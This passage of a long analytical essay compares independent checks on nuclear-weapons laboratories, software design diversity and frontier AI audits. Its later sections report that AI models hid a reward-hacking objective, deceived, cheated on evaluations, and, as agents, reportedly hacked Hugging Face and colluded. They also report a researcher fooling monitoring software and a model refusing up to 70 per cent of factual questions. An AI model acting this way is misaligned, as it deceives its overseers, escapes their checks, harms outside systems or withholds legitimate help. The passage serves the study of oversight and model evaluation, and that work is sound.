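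The lines of reporting have since come to overlap more. AWE has belonged to the ministry since July 2021, and its chief executive answers to the Chief of Defence Nuclear, whom NRAC also advises. One of the council's two sponsors is the managing director of the ministry's Warhead Group, and the Defence Nuclear Organisation provides the council's budget and secretariat, according to NRAC's *About us*. The council can still go to its other sponsor, the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, who does not run the warhead programme. But most of the people who receive the council's criticism are also responsible for the work it criticises.

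Regulators do not make up for the lack of a rival laboratory. The Office for Nuclear Regulation oversees safety at Aldermaston but has no authority over warhead design, which falls to a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence. The council's reports are classified and the ministry keeps the names of the council's members secret, so there is no public record of whether the council has ever found an error in a warhead.

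### What Britain gets from the Americans

The American laboratories are the closest thing Aldermaston has to a rival. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain tested its weapons in Nevada and gained access to American experience and test data. O'Nions and colleagues say this is partly why Britain needed so few tests of its own. They also say the two countries approach warhead science somewhat differently, which allows each to check the other's methods. O'Nions and both colleagues worked for the ministry or Aldermaston, but the safety signal case supports their point about checking, because in that case a British reviewer corrected an American laboratory.

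Britain will depend more on such checks for its next warhead, Astraea, which will be its first to enter service without underground tests. The government says Britain and the United States are developing Astraea and the American W93 in parallel, with "each nation" producing its own design (UK Defence Journal, *Britain developing new sovereign nuclear warhead*). However, *Dependent Deterrent?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, quotes the defence ministry's most senior civil servant as acknowledging "a very close connection" between the two in design and production.

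The closer that connection is, the less an American endorsement of Astraea will be worth, because both warheads could contain the same mistake. Los Alamos is responsible for the W93, so Livermore may be the better critic for Britain to consult. Britain would then also benefit from the American decision to keep two laboratories. Some of the experimental evidence will come from France. The War Zone's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead* describes a facility there that Britain and France manage jointly and where each country does its own experiments.

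Several people told Knight that the council might need to examine Aldermaston's international collaboration more closely. Otherwise, Aldermaston could choose which foreign experts to consult, and on which questions, without anyone in Britain asking what it had left out.

### Chelyabinsk-70

The Soviet Union also began with one weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, and in 1955 it founded a second in the Urals, Chelyabinsk-70. Russian accounts usually give two reasons: a laboratory farther from the western border might survive a war that destroyed the first, and competition would make both work harder. Many of the original staff, including the first scientific director, Kirill Shchelkin, came from Arzamas-16 and brought much of its training and assumptions with them.

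Veterans of Chelyabinsk-70 credit the laboratory with the first thermonuclear weapon to enter Soviet service, which it tested in 1957, and later with smaller and lighter warheads. Like the claims Livermore's admirers make about Polaris, these concern new designs rather than one laboratory finding a mistake in the other's work. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, briefed the National Academies committee in 2014 on peer review and competition in the Russian laboratories, but the chapters on past and current practice in the committee's report do not include what he said.

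Andrei Sakharov, the leading hydrogen bomb designer at Arzamas-16, recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 the two laboratories had prepared powerful bombs so similar that he saw no point in testing both. He expected the fallout from an unnecessary explosion to kill people and tried to have one of the tests cancelled, but neither laboratory wanted to give up its test, and he failed. Sakharov worked for one of the competing laboratories, but he was arguing for fewer explosions at a time when his profession depended on them.

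### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Separate staff | Separate methods | Reported to | Protection from closure | Error it is known to have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts at wartime Los Alamos | Different groups, one laboratory | Two bomb designs | Oppenheimer | None | None; Segrè's measurements exposed the fault |
| Ulam's calculations, 1950 | A few staff and consultants | Hand and computer calculations | Los Alamos management | None, but the task was short | Teller's design would not work |
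| Sandia's two sites | Separate teams, shared component groups | Different system designs | Sandia management | None; later combined | None named |
| Sandia's assessment team | Sandia staff on terms of up to three years | Not public | Laboratory director | None known | None named |
| Britain's advisory council | Part-time members, many of them former insiders | Mostly questions | Ministry of Defence | Periodic government reviews | None public |
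| Chelyabinsk-70 | Separate laboratory | Its own designs | The same ministry as its rival | Its own site and weapons work | None named |

The two errors at Los Alamos were each found through a new measurement or a new calculation. No permanent rival team found either one. For detecting errors, using a different method seems to have mattered more than having a separate organisation. However, six arrangements are too few to be sure, and a successful internal check might leave no public record.

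Reporting directly to the top helps a critic get a hearing, but it doesn't help anyone notice what is wrong. Sandia's assessment team has had direct access to the director for decades, yet it still took someone from Aldermaston to notice the problem with the safety signal. At Livermore, by contrast, staff doubted the X-ray laser early on but had difficulty getting a correction to Washington.

Internal checks worked best on questions that somebody already knew were open, such as whether the hydrogen bomb would work or whether a part was wearing out, and less well on mathematics that everyone at Sandia had accepted. Los Alamos has a related weakness in handling defects in stored weapons. Its managers ask for outside review when they think a defect could have significant effects, and otherwise rely on an internal review or none (National Academies). If they underestimate a defect, they may therefore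 not call in another laboratory.

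## Why independent teams make the same mistakes

A second team can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same one. Los Alamos and Livermore both misjudged how radioactive decay would affect their ageing weapons, so neither would have corrected the other. A handful of such cases is too few to show how often two teams make the same mistake. Software engineers have better evidence because they can ask many people to write the same program and then run every version a million times.

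In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. By 1986 engineers had used pairs of programs in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signals. The case for the technique depended on separately written programs failing independently. If they did, two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

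### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

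Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct answers, for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

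Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But in the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' separate failure rates imply that this would have happened about 127 times. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where less than one such case would have been expected. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

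Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so bad habits learned from the same teachers cannot explain all the joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program that failed only 936 times in all failed on every one of them.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one task, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. The points are on a line if the angle at any one of them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Both faults arose because students had separately misunderstood the geometry or the arithmetic, not because of the specification.

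Knight and Leveson suggest, as one of several explanations, that people may make many different mistakes but debugging removes most of the unusual ones. The mistakes that survive would then be the subtle ones that many people make, including the people who write the tests.

### The critics and the reply

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They chose which of the critics' passages to quote, so the critics' case may have been stronger than it appears there.

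The critics complained that the programs were small classroom exercises, written without a prescribed method and poorly tested. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they admitted that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. They added that UCLA had also used students. One of Knight and Leveson's students had more than ten years of professional experience, and his or her program still failed on the same inputs as the program of a student with none. This is only one case, and the experiment cannot show how a group of professionals would have done. But the critics had no evidence that professionals would make more varied mistakes, and shared professional training might well make their mistakes more similar.

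A second complaint was that UCLA had obtained a different result. In its study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. An experiment led by NASA tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it. One of the critics, John Kelly, was part of that team.

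The critics made a better point about joint failure, arguing that a system gives a wrong result only when its versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but the critics' definition is more useful to a reviewer, since two laboratories with different wrong answers would at least know that something was wrong. The distinction seems to have made little difference in this experiment. When Knight and Leveson compared the programs' outputs one at a time, as a critic had suggested, they got the same results, so the programs that failed together were probably wrong about the same thing.

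A second program can still be useful. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed by majority vote. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as the single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a sponsor could not have counted on getting the average improvement.

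### Hard questions

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why teams that never speak to each other might fail on the same questions, which is that some questions are harder than others.

Suppose that a team chosen at random gets question x wrong with probability θ(x), and let p be the average of θ over all the questions. Two teams work separately. On any given question, one team's failure has no effect on the other's, so both get it wrong with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all the questions gives

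probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

Here Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between questions. Someone who assumed independence would leave it out and expect p². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every question is equally hard, so two completely separate teams can still fail together more often than independence predicts.

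The effect can be very large. Suppose 2 per cent of questions are hard and a team gets each of them wrong half the time, while nobody gets the other questions wrong.

p = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

p² = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

probability that both fail = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

Var(θ) = 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049

In the example, each team is right 99 per cent of the time, but they fail together fifty times as often as they would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a sponsor paying for a second team as a check would get the right answer from it in 99 of every 100 cases where the first was wrong. Here the second team is right in only 50, because the first team's mistakes are all on hard questions. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, makes the same point about the software that flies an aircraft. If one version fails during a landing in severe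 wind shear, the situation was probably difficult to program for, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Adding a third team and taking a majority vote would not help in this example. The majority would be wrong on half of the hard questions, so the vote would fail on 1 per cent of all questions, as often as a single team. When most teams get a question wrong, adding more teams makes the vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee gave a milder example, in which programs failed twice in every 10,000 runs. They calculated how many programs it would take for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs. The answer was five if the programs failed independently, but 17 if difficulty varied. They invented the spread of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

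The model describes an average over all the teams that might have done the work. It does not predict how two particular teams will do. Nobody can measure θ for a real question without giving that question to many teams.

### Teams that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams came from the same pool, so a question that was hard for one was equally hard for the others. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty, θA(x) or θB(x), and its own average difficulty, pA or pB.

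probability that both fail = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if questions that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two teams are less likely to both be wrong than they would be if their errors were independent.

If the earlier example includes two methods, each still has trouble with 2 per cent of questions, and a team still gets those wrong half the time, but the methods may have trouble with different questions.

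| Questions that are hard for both methods | Both teams wrong | Compared with independence | First team's mistakes that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all the hard ones) | 0.005 | 50 times as often | 50% |
| 1% (half of them) | 0.0025 | 25 times as often | 75% |
| 0.04% | 0.0001 | The same | 99% |
| None | 0 | Never | 100% |

Even when the methods differ on half the hard questions, they fail together 25 times as often as independence predicts. Multiplying their failure rates gives the correct joint rate only when they differ on nearly all the hard questions.

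It is not clear that real teams ever achieve a negative correlation between their failures. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from the data of Knight and Leveson's experiment, and it was positive. It was negative in another experiment, in which researchers deliberately put errors into programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They do think that using different methods will usually reduce joint failures if the methods are about equally good. If one team used a very different but much worse method, the pair could be less reliable than two teams using the better one.

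### The two weapons laboratories

Nobody can calculate the covariance between Los Alamos's and Livermore's errors, but the factors that raise or lower it are fairly clear. The labs' different computer codes and rival plutonium models lower it, and the old rule against duplicating Los Alamos designs probably did too.

Both laboratories fit their models to the same nuclear tests, so any gap in the test record affects both. Staff move between them, and their physicists learn from much the same textbooks. Knight and Leveson let the students in their experiment consult any reference book, reasoning that two companies would also use the same ones. The students still had some of the same gaps in their knowledge of geometry. Using different codes does not protect against a wrong assumption that both laboratories share, such as the one behind the failed Castle Bravo prediction.

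Sharing data can still be worthwhile for the laboratories. Suppose they begin in the second row of the table, where each has trouble with 2 per cent of questions and half of those are hard for both. After they share everything they know, each has trouble with only 1 per cent of questions, but these are the same for both. Each laboratory now makes half as many mistakes, and they are both wrong as often as before, on 0.25 per cent of questions. But the second laboratory now avoids only half of the first one's mistakes instead of three quarters, so its review is less useful.

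Isolation can also make mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the teams would have had to limit communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Two isolated laboratories could likewise misunderstand what the military wanted without anyone noticing.

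The National Academies see peer review as protection against an unstated assumption or ingrained habit that biases an analysis. A rival gives that protection only if it has different habits. The laboratories trust a result when their models agree, but the models may share an error. The same weakness affects a shortcut that some software engineers had proposed, which was to test two programs by running them side by side and accepting the output wherever the two matched. Knight and Leveson pointed out that earlier experiments had used this shortcut and so could easily have missed shared errors.

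The laboratories correct the errors that make them disagree, but an error they share can stay in both models for decades. Shared errors may therefore make up a growing proportion of those that remain. Littlewood raised a similar possibility about engineered systems in general, that better components might fail together in a larger share of cases, but found little hard evidence either way.

### Correlated errors among AI models

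Some evidence now comes from AI, where researchers can ask dozens of models from different companies the same questions and see whether the models choose the same wrong answers.

An early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared 37 language models on a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Some of these cases could be errors in the answer key rather than mistakes by the models.

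*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models, in three datasets. Two contain test results, one for 349 models and the other for 71, and the study used them to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The third contains predictions about résumés from 20 models, and the study measured whether their errors were correlated. The models made the same mistakes to a substantial degree.

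Models with a common origin often made the same mistakes. Two models from Meta, one built on a relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More surprisingly, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. A buyer who used these two models to check each other because they came from different companies would have caught almost none of those errors.

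More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This fits Littlewood's worry about better components, though it doesn't show the cause. Good models may have learned from similar data, or they may get the easy questions right and make most of their mistakes on the hard ones. Either way, a developer who replaces a weak checker with a stronger one may gain less than they would expect from the accuracy figures.

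*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. The study tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. But if 15 reasonably good models had failed independently, a vote should have beaten any one of them.

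Developers also use one model to judge the answers of another. If the judge would have given the same wrong answer, it will probably mark that answer as correct. It may still do better than these figures suggest, since finding a flaw in another model's reasoning can be easier than answering a question unaided.

AI has also made N-version programming cheap. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, says that cost was long a major obstacle and that people have begun to experiment with having AI write many programs from one specification. But if a single model writes all of them, they are closer to repeated attempts by one team than to the work of 27 students who had never discussed their programs with each other.

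Encouragingly, at least one of the 15 models in the Colombian study was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that most of the models missed, but an investigator who looked into every disagreement might find it, if there were some way to tell which model was right. In law, that means checking the statutes, much as the weapons laboratories went back to the measurements for plutonium.

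## How AI developers have checked their own and each other's models

Models from different companies often share mistakes, but one company's researchers may still notice something that another company's researchers missed. Since 2025, AI developers have let rivals and outside groups examine some of their models. As with the weapons laboratories, the value of these checks depends on whether the checkers could have done the work themselves, how much they could see, and whether anyone had to act on what they found.

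### Anthropic's planted fault

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an auditing test in 2025. One team trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known faults in the automatic systems that score a model's answers during training. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the objective.

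The result suggests that access matters a great deal. But only one team had to work without it, so that team's skill or luck could also explain the failure. A real audit would also be harder than a staged exercise, in which the investigators have reason to suspect a fault and the people who planted it can tell them at the end whether they were right.

### Anthropic and OpenAI exchange tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own alignment tests on models the other had already released. These tests check for unwanted behaviour, such as helping with crimes or deceiving users. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) published its own results on the same day.

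The two companies were peers in the strict sense, since each had built models like the ones it was testing. They tested each other's models through the connection that paying customers use to send text and receive answers, and neither could look inside them. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the tests. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer, but Anthropic could not use any test that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

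Anthropic had a version of Claude hold thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two of its own. OpenAI's o3 did as well as the Claude models or better on most measures, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. Those two models gave simulated users detailed help with drug recipes and plans for terrorist attacks when their instructions encouraged it, usually after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional.

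OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, which kept errors down but made Claude less useful. Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse at resisting some other attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI also ran the models 100 times in each of 13 staged situations designed to elicit deception. The two companies' models did about equally well. But when Opus 4 deceived, its reasoning often avoided language about lying, whereas o3's tended to include the plan openly. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch deception could therefore miss more of it in Opus 4.

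OpenAI treated Anthropic's results mostly as confirmation of problems it was already working on, though it said that the tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour covered areas it had not given priority. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, but it named only broad areas such as robustness and following instructions. The exchange produced better measurements of known weaknesses, but nothing as specific as the mathematical error that the British reviewer found in Sandia's safety signal.

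Testing each other's models exposed faults in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with the unfamiliar way they had to use tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations, which made the results on deception harder to interpret. After allowing for mistakes by its automatic grader in one test, OpenAI found that Claude performed about as well as o3. People attacking OpenAI's own models had written many of the company's prompts, so these may have missed weaknesses that only Claude had.

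Neither AI company knew its rival's models as well as Livermore came to know the W80, so some of the differences they measured probably came from inexperience with those models. Anthropic's results also depended heavily on Claude, which scored the conversations, including those with other Claude models. Claude's scoring was usually blind to the model's identity, but it could still miss a fault that it shared with that model. In a second Anthropic test, in which a different Claude model chose its own lines of questioning, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

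The results came too late to affect any decision to release the models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the two companies published their findings, and neither could have required the other to change anything. Commercial rivalry also limits such exchanges. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. Unlike the weapons laboratories, the AI companies have no common owner to make them share, and a company that lets a competitor study its models closely may help that competitor copy them.

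Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because the exercises take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use could achieve more. Shared tests would take less work, but developers who all used the same ones could miss the same problems.

### METR reviews Anthropic's arguments

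Anthropic has given outsiders more information when asking them to review its risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came with a review by Anthropic staff and another by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR saw drafts both with and without the passages that Anthropic removed for publication (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

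METR does not train frontier models, so it is not a peer of the people who built Claude. But it could have done much of the analysis in a risk report, and it has its own tests of what models can do. The red teams that GAO studied at the weapons laboratories could only question the people who had done the work, so METR has an advantage over them.

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the full text, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it thought Anthropic had overstated some of the evidence.

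One objection was that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better than in ordinary use. Anthropic had not examined this possibility closely enough, and its tests had missed some minor misconduct. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating 19 times on METR's tasks and the previous model five times, though it had checked the two models differently. As with Ulam's calculations and the British review of Sandia, a different approach revealed something the original team's methods had missed.

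METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who said whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months if they improved the tools around it. Three thought this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that the employees might have felt pressure to change their minds.

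The review improved the report. After Anthropic revised it, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. By asking questions privately, METR also learned things that a public reader could not have known. For example, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. That was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the other experiments.

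METR was harsher about a second report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because it could not do so. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the evidence inadequate. The argument rested mainly on the same survey, in which the lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%". An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent and one who thought it was 49 per cent would have given the same answer. Anthropic had also counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, although that person had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic's replies and expected the company to correct the report.

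METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own measurements and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. In its review of the sabotage report, it had also cited the lack of major incidents since release. Public use was therefore a kind of test that gave METR evidence from outside Anthropic. But this evidence arrived only after the public had been exposed to any risk, whereas the weapons laboratories usually tested a warhead before deploying it. Such evidence will be missing whenever a developer has to judge a model before release or keeps one for its own use.

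METR had no power over Anthropic's decisions, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. Anthropic vetoed neither, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor point, which METR revised to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review. METR is in a weaker position than the independent assessment teams, because the law requires a laboratory director to summarise those teams' findings in the letter to the President.

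Anthropic's policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking an outside review of every risk report, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so when Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026.

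Reviewers who see only published evidence can check much less. In September 2026, *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's claim that its model Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right but objected that it relied on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of their work. They also estimated that in one test the human participants had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, which could have made the model look less capable. They could not tell from the published evidence whether the experts had judged well.

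### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the break-in. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a joint 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

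The outsiders had unusually good access. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)). They reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts (SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026)).

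The outsiders' main addition was the finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack, whereas earlier accounts suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed at a security conference that the agents coordinated through a message board, so the outsiders were partly adding detail to a known story. They also quoted the agents' reasoning. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, OpenAI's own report contained almost none of this reasoning, which left readers dependent on the company's interpretation.

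Some of the most damaging information came from OpenAI itself. It acknowledged warning signs weeks before the break-in and found evidence that its own training may have played a part, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outsiders had a narrower assignment, since OpenAI had asked them to assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that their assessment informed the company's own analysis, so where the two reports agree, they are not fully independent confirmation.

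Afterward, people disagreed mostly about how serious the incident was. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Critics thought OpenAI was treating it as a mostly ordinary engineering problem.

OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could study. Fortune says the company asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, although Redwood Research (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This is reassuring about the material they saw, but there may be relevant records they didn't know to ask for.

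A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, along with control over what they publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs encouraged the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so six days at OpenAI was probably enough to establish much of what the agents did but not why they became inclined to do it.

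### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR had already tried something similar. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

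An outsider could hardly have discovered this through customer access to Claude, because the weakness was in Anthropic's internal safeguards, not the model. Anthropic would also have had good reason to keep a competitor's staff away from those systems. METR can work with several rivals, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It can therefore compare safeguards that the companies would not readily show each other, though it has never built a frontier model itself.

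Embedded evaluators could find problems before a model's release, when the developer can still fix them easily. But a company that invites them in can narrow their assignment or ask them to leave. It could give them some protection by agreeing in advance to let them publish their objections before it releases a model.

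## Could a single AGI project contain its own rival?

Anthropic and OpenAI could test each other's models because they were separate companies. A government that merged them into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end such tests, and the people best able to criticise the work would all have the same employer. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. The project would do all the frontier AI development in a country or an alliance, so a rival developer would have to come from inside it.

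### Proposals for one project

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the project's supplies national priority. These measures would speed up the work but would not provide anyone to check it. They also might not produce a single project, since the government could pay several companies and leave them separate.

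By late 2026 the American government was more deeply involved in AI, but the companies were still competing. Early that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely, according to SoylentNews. In June officials were considering public stakes in AI companies, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026). A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that Altman had suggested leading companies give US sovereign funds five per cent of their equity. If the government owned part of each company, it might find it easier to make them cooperate, but they would remain separate.

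Altman has also discussed three scenarios with his staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. In one, the main laboratories merge or channel their research through an international consortium. He reportedly prefers an international inspection agency. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed nationalization. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued that a technology so dangerous should not belong to oligarchs. In early December, the blogger Zvi's *AI #197* was still comparing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

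Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a plan modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries formed to run communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project and ban large training runs outside it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions, including the choice of developer, would need two thirds. The project would hire "a company or companies" to build AGI. The plan therefore allows two developers, although it does not require them to check each other.

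### The case for and against centralising

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). With no Western competitor to beat, a single project would have less reason to neglect safety. It would also have fewer systems to protect and more money for security. It could pool the computing power of all Western developers, which might give it a large enough lead over China to pause at a dangerous moment.

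They question how much of this would happen. China might centralise its own work in response and try harder to steal the models. If politicians had justified the project as a race against China, they might find it hard to pause even with a long lead. Governments could also use regulation to restrain competition between companies, without merging them.

They see concentration of power as the main cost. A single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the skill to detect malpractice and a reason to expose it. Someone inside could, for example, train a model to be secretly loyal to a small group, with less risk that another developer would find out. They guess that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but they are very uncertain, and think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

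Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object mainly to secrecy. They expect a secret military project to destroy public trust and encourage a race with China. They prefer a public programme like Apollo that would fund technical approaches companies neglect, partly in case China finds a better approach. Such a programme would preserve some of the variety in methods that a merger could remove.

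Forethought's international plan tentatively favours a project run by several democracies, but its author has become more hesitant since first writing it. One reason is that the author now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

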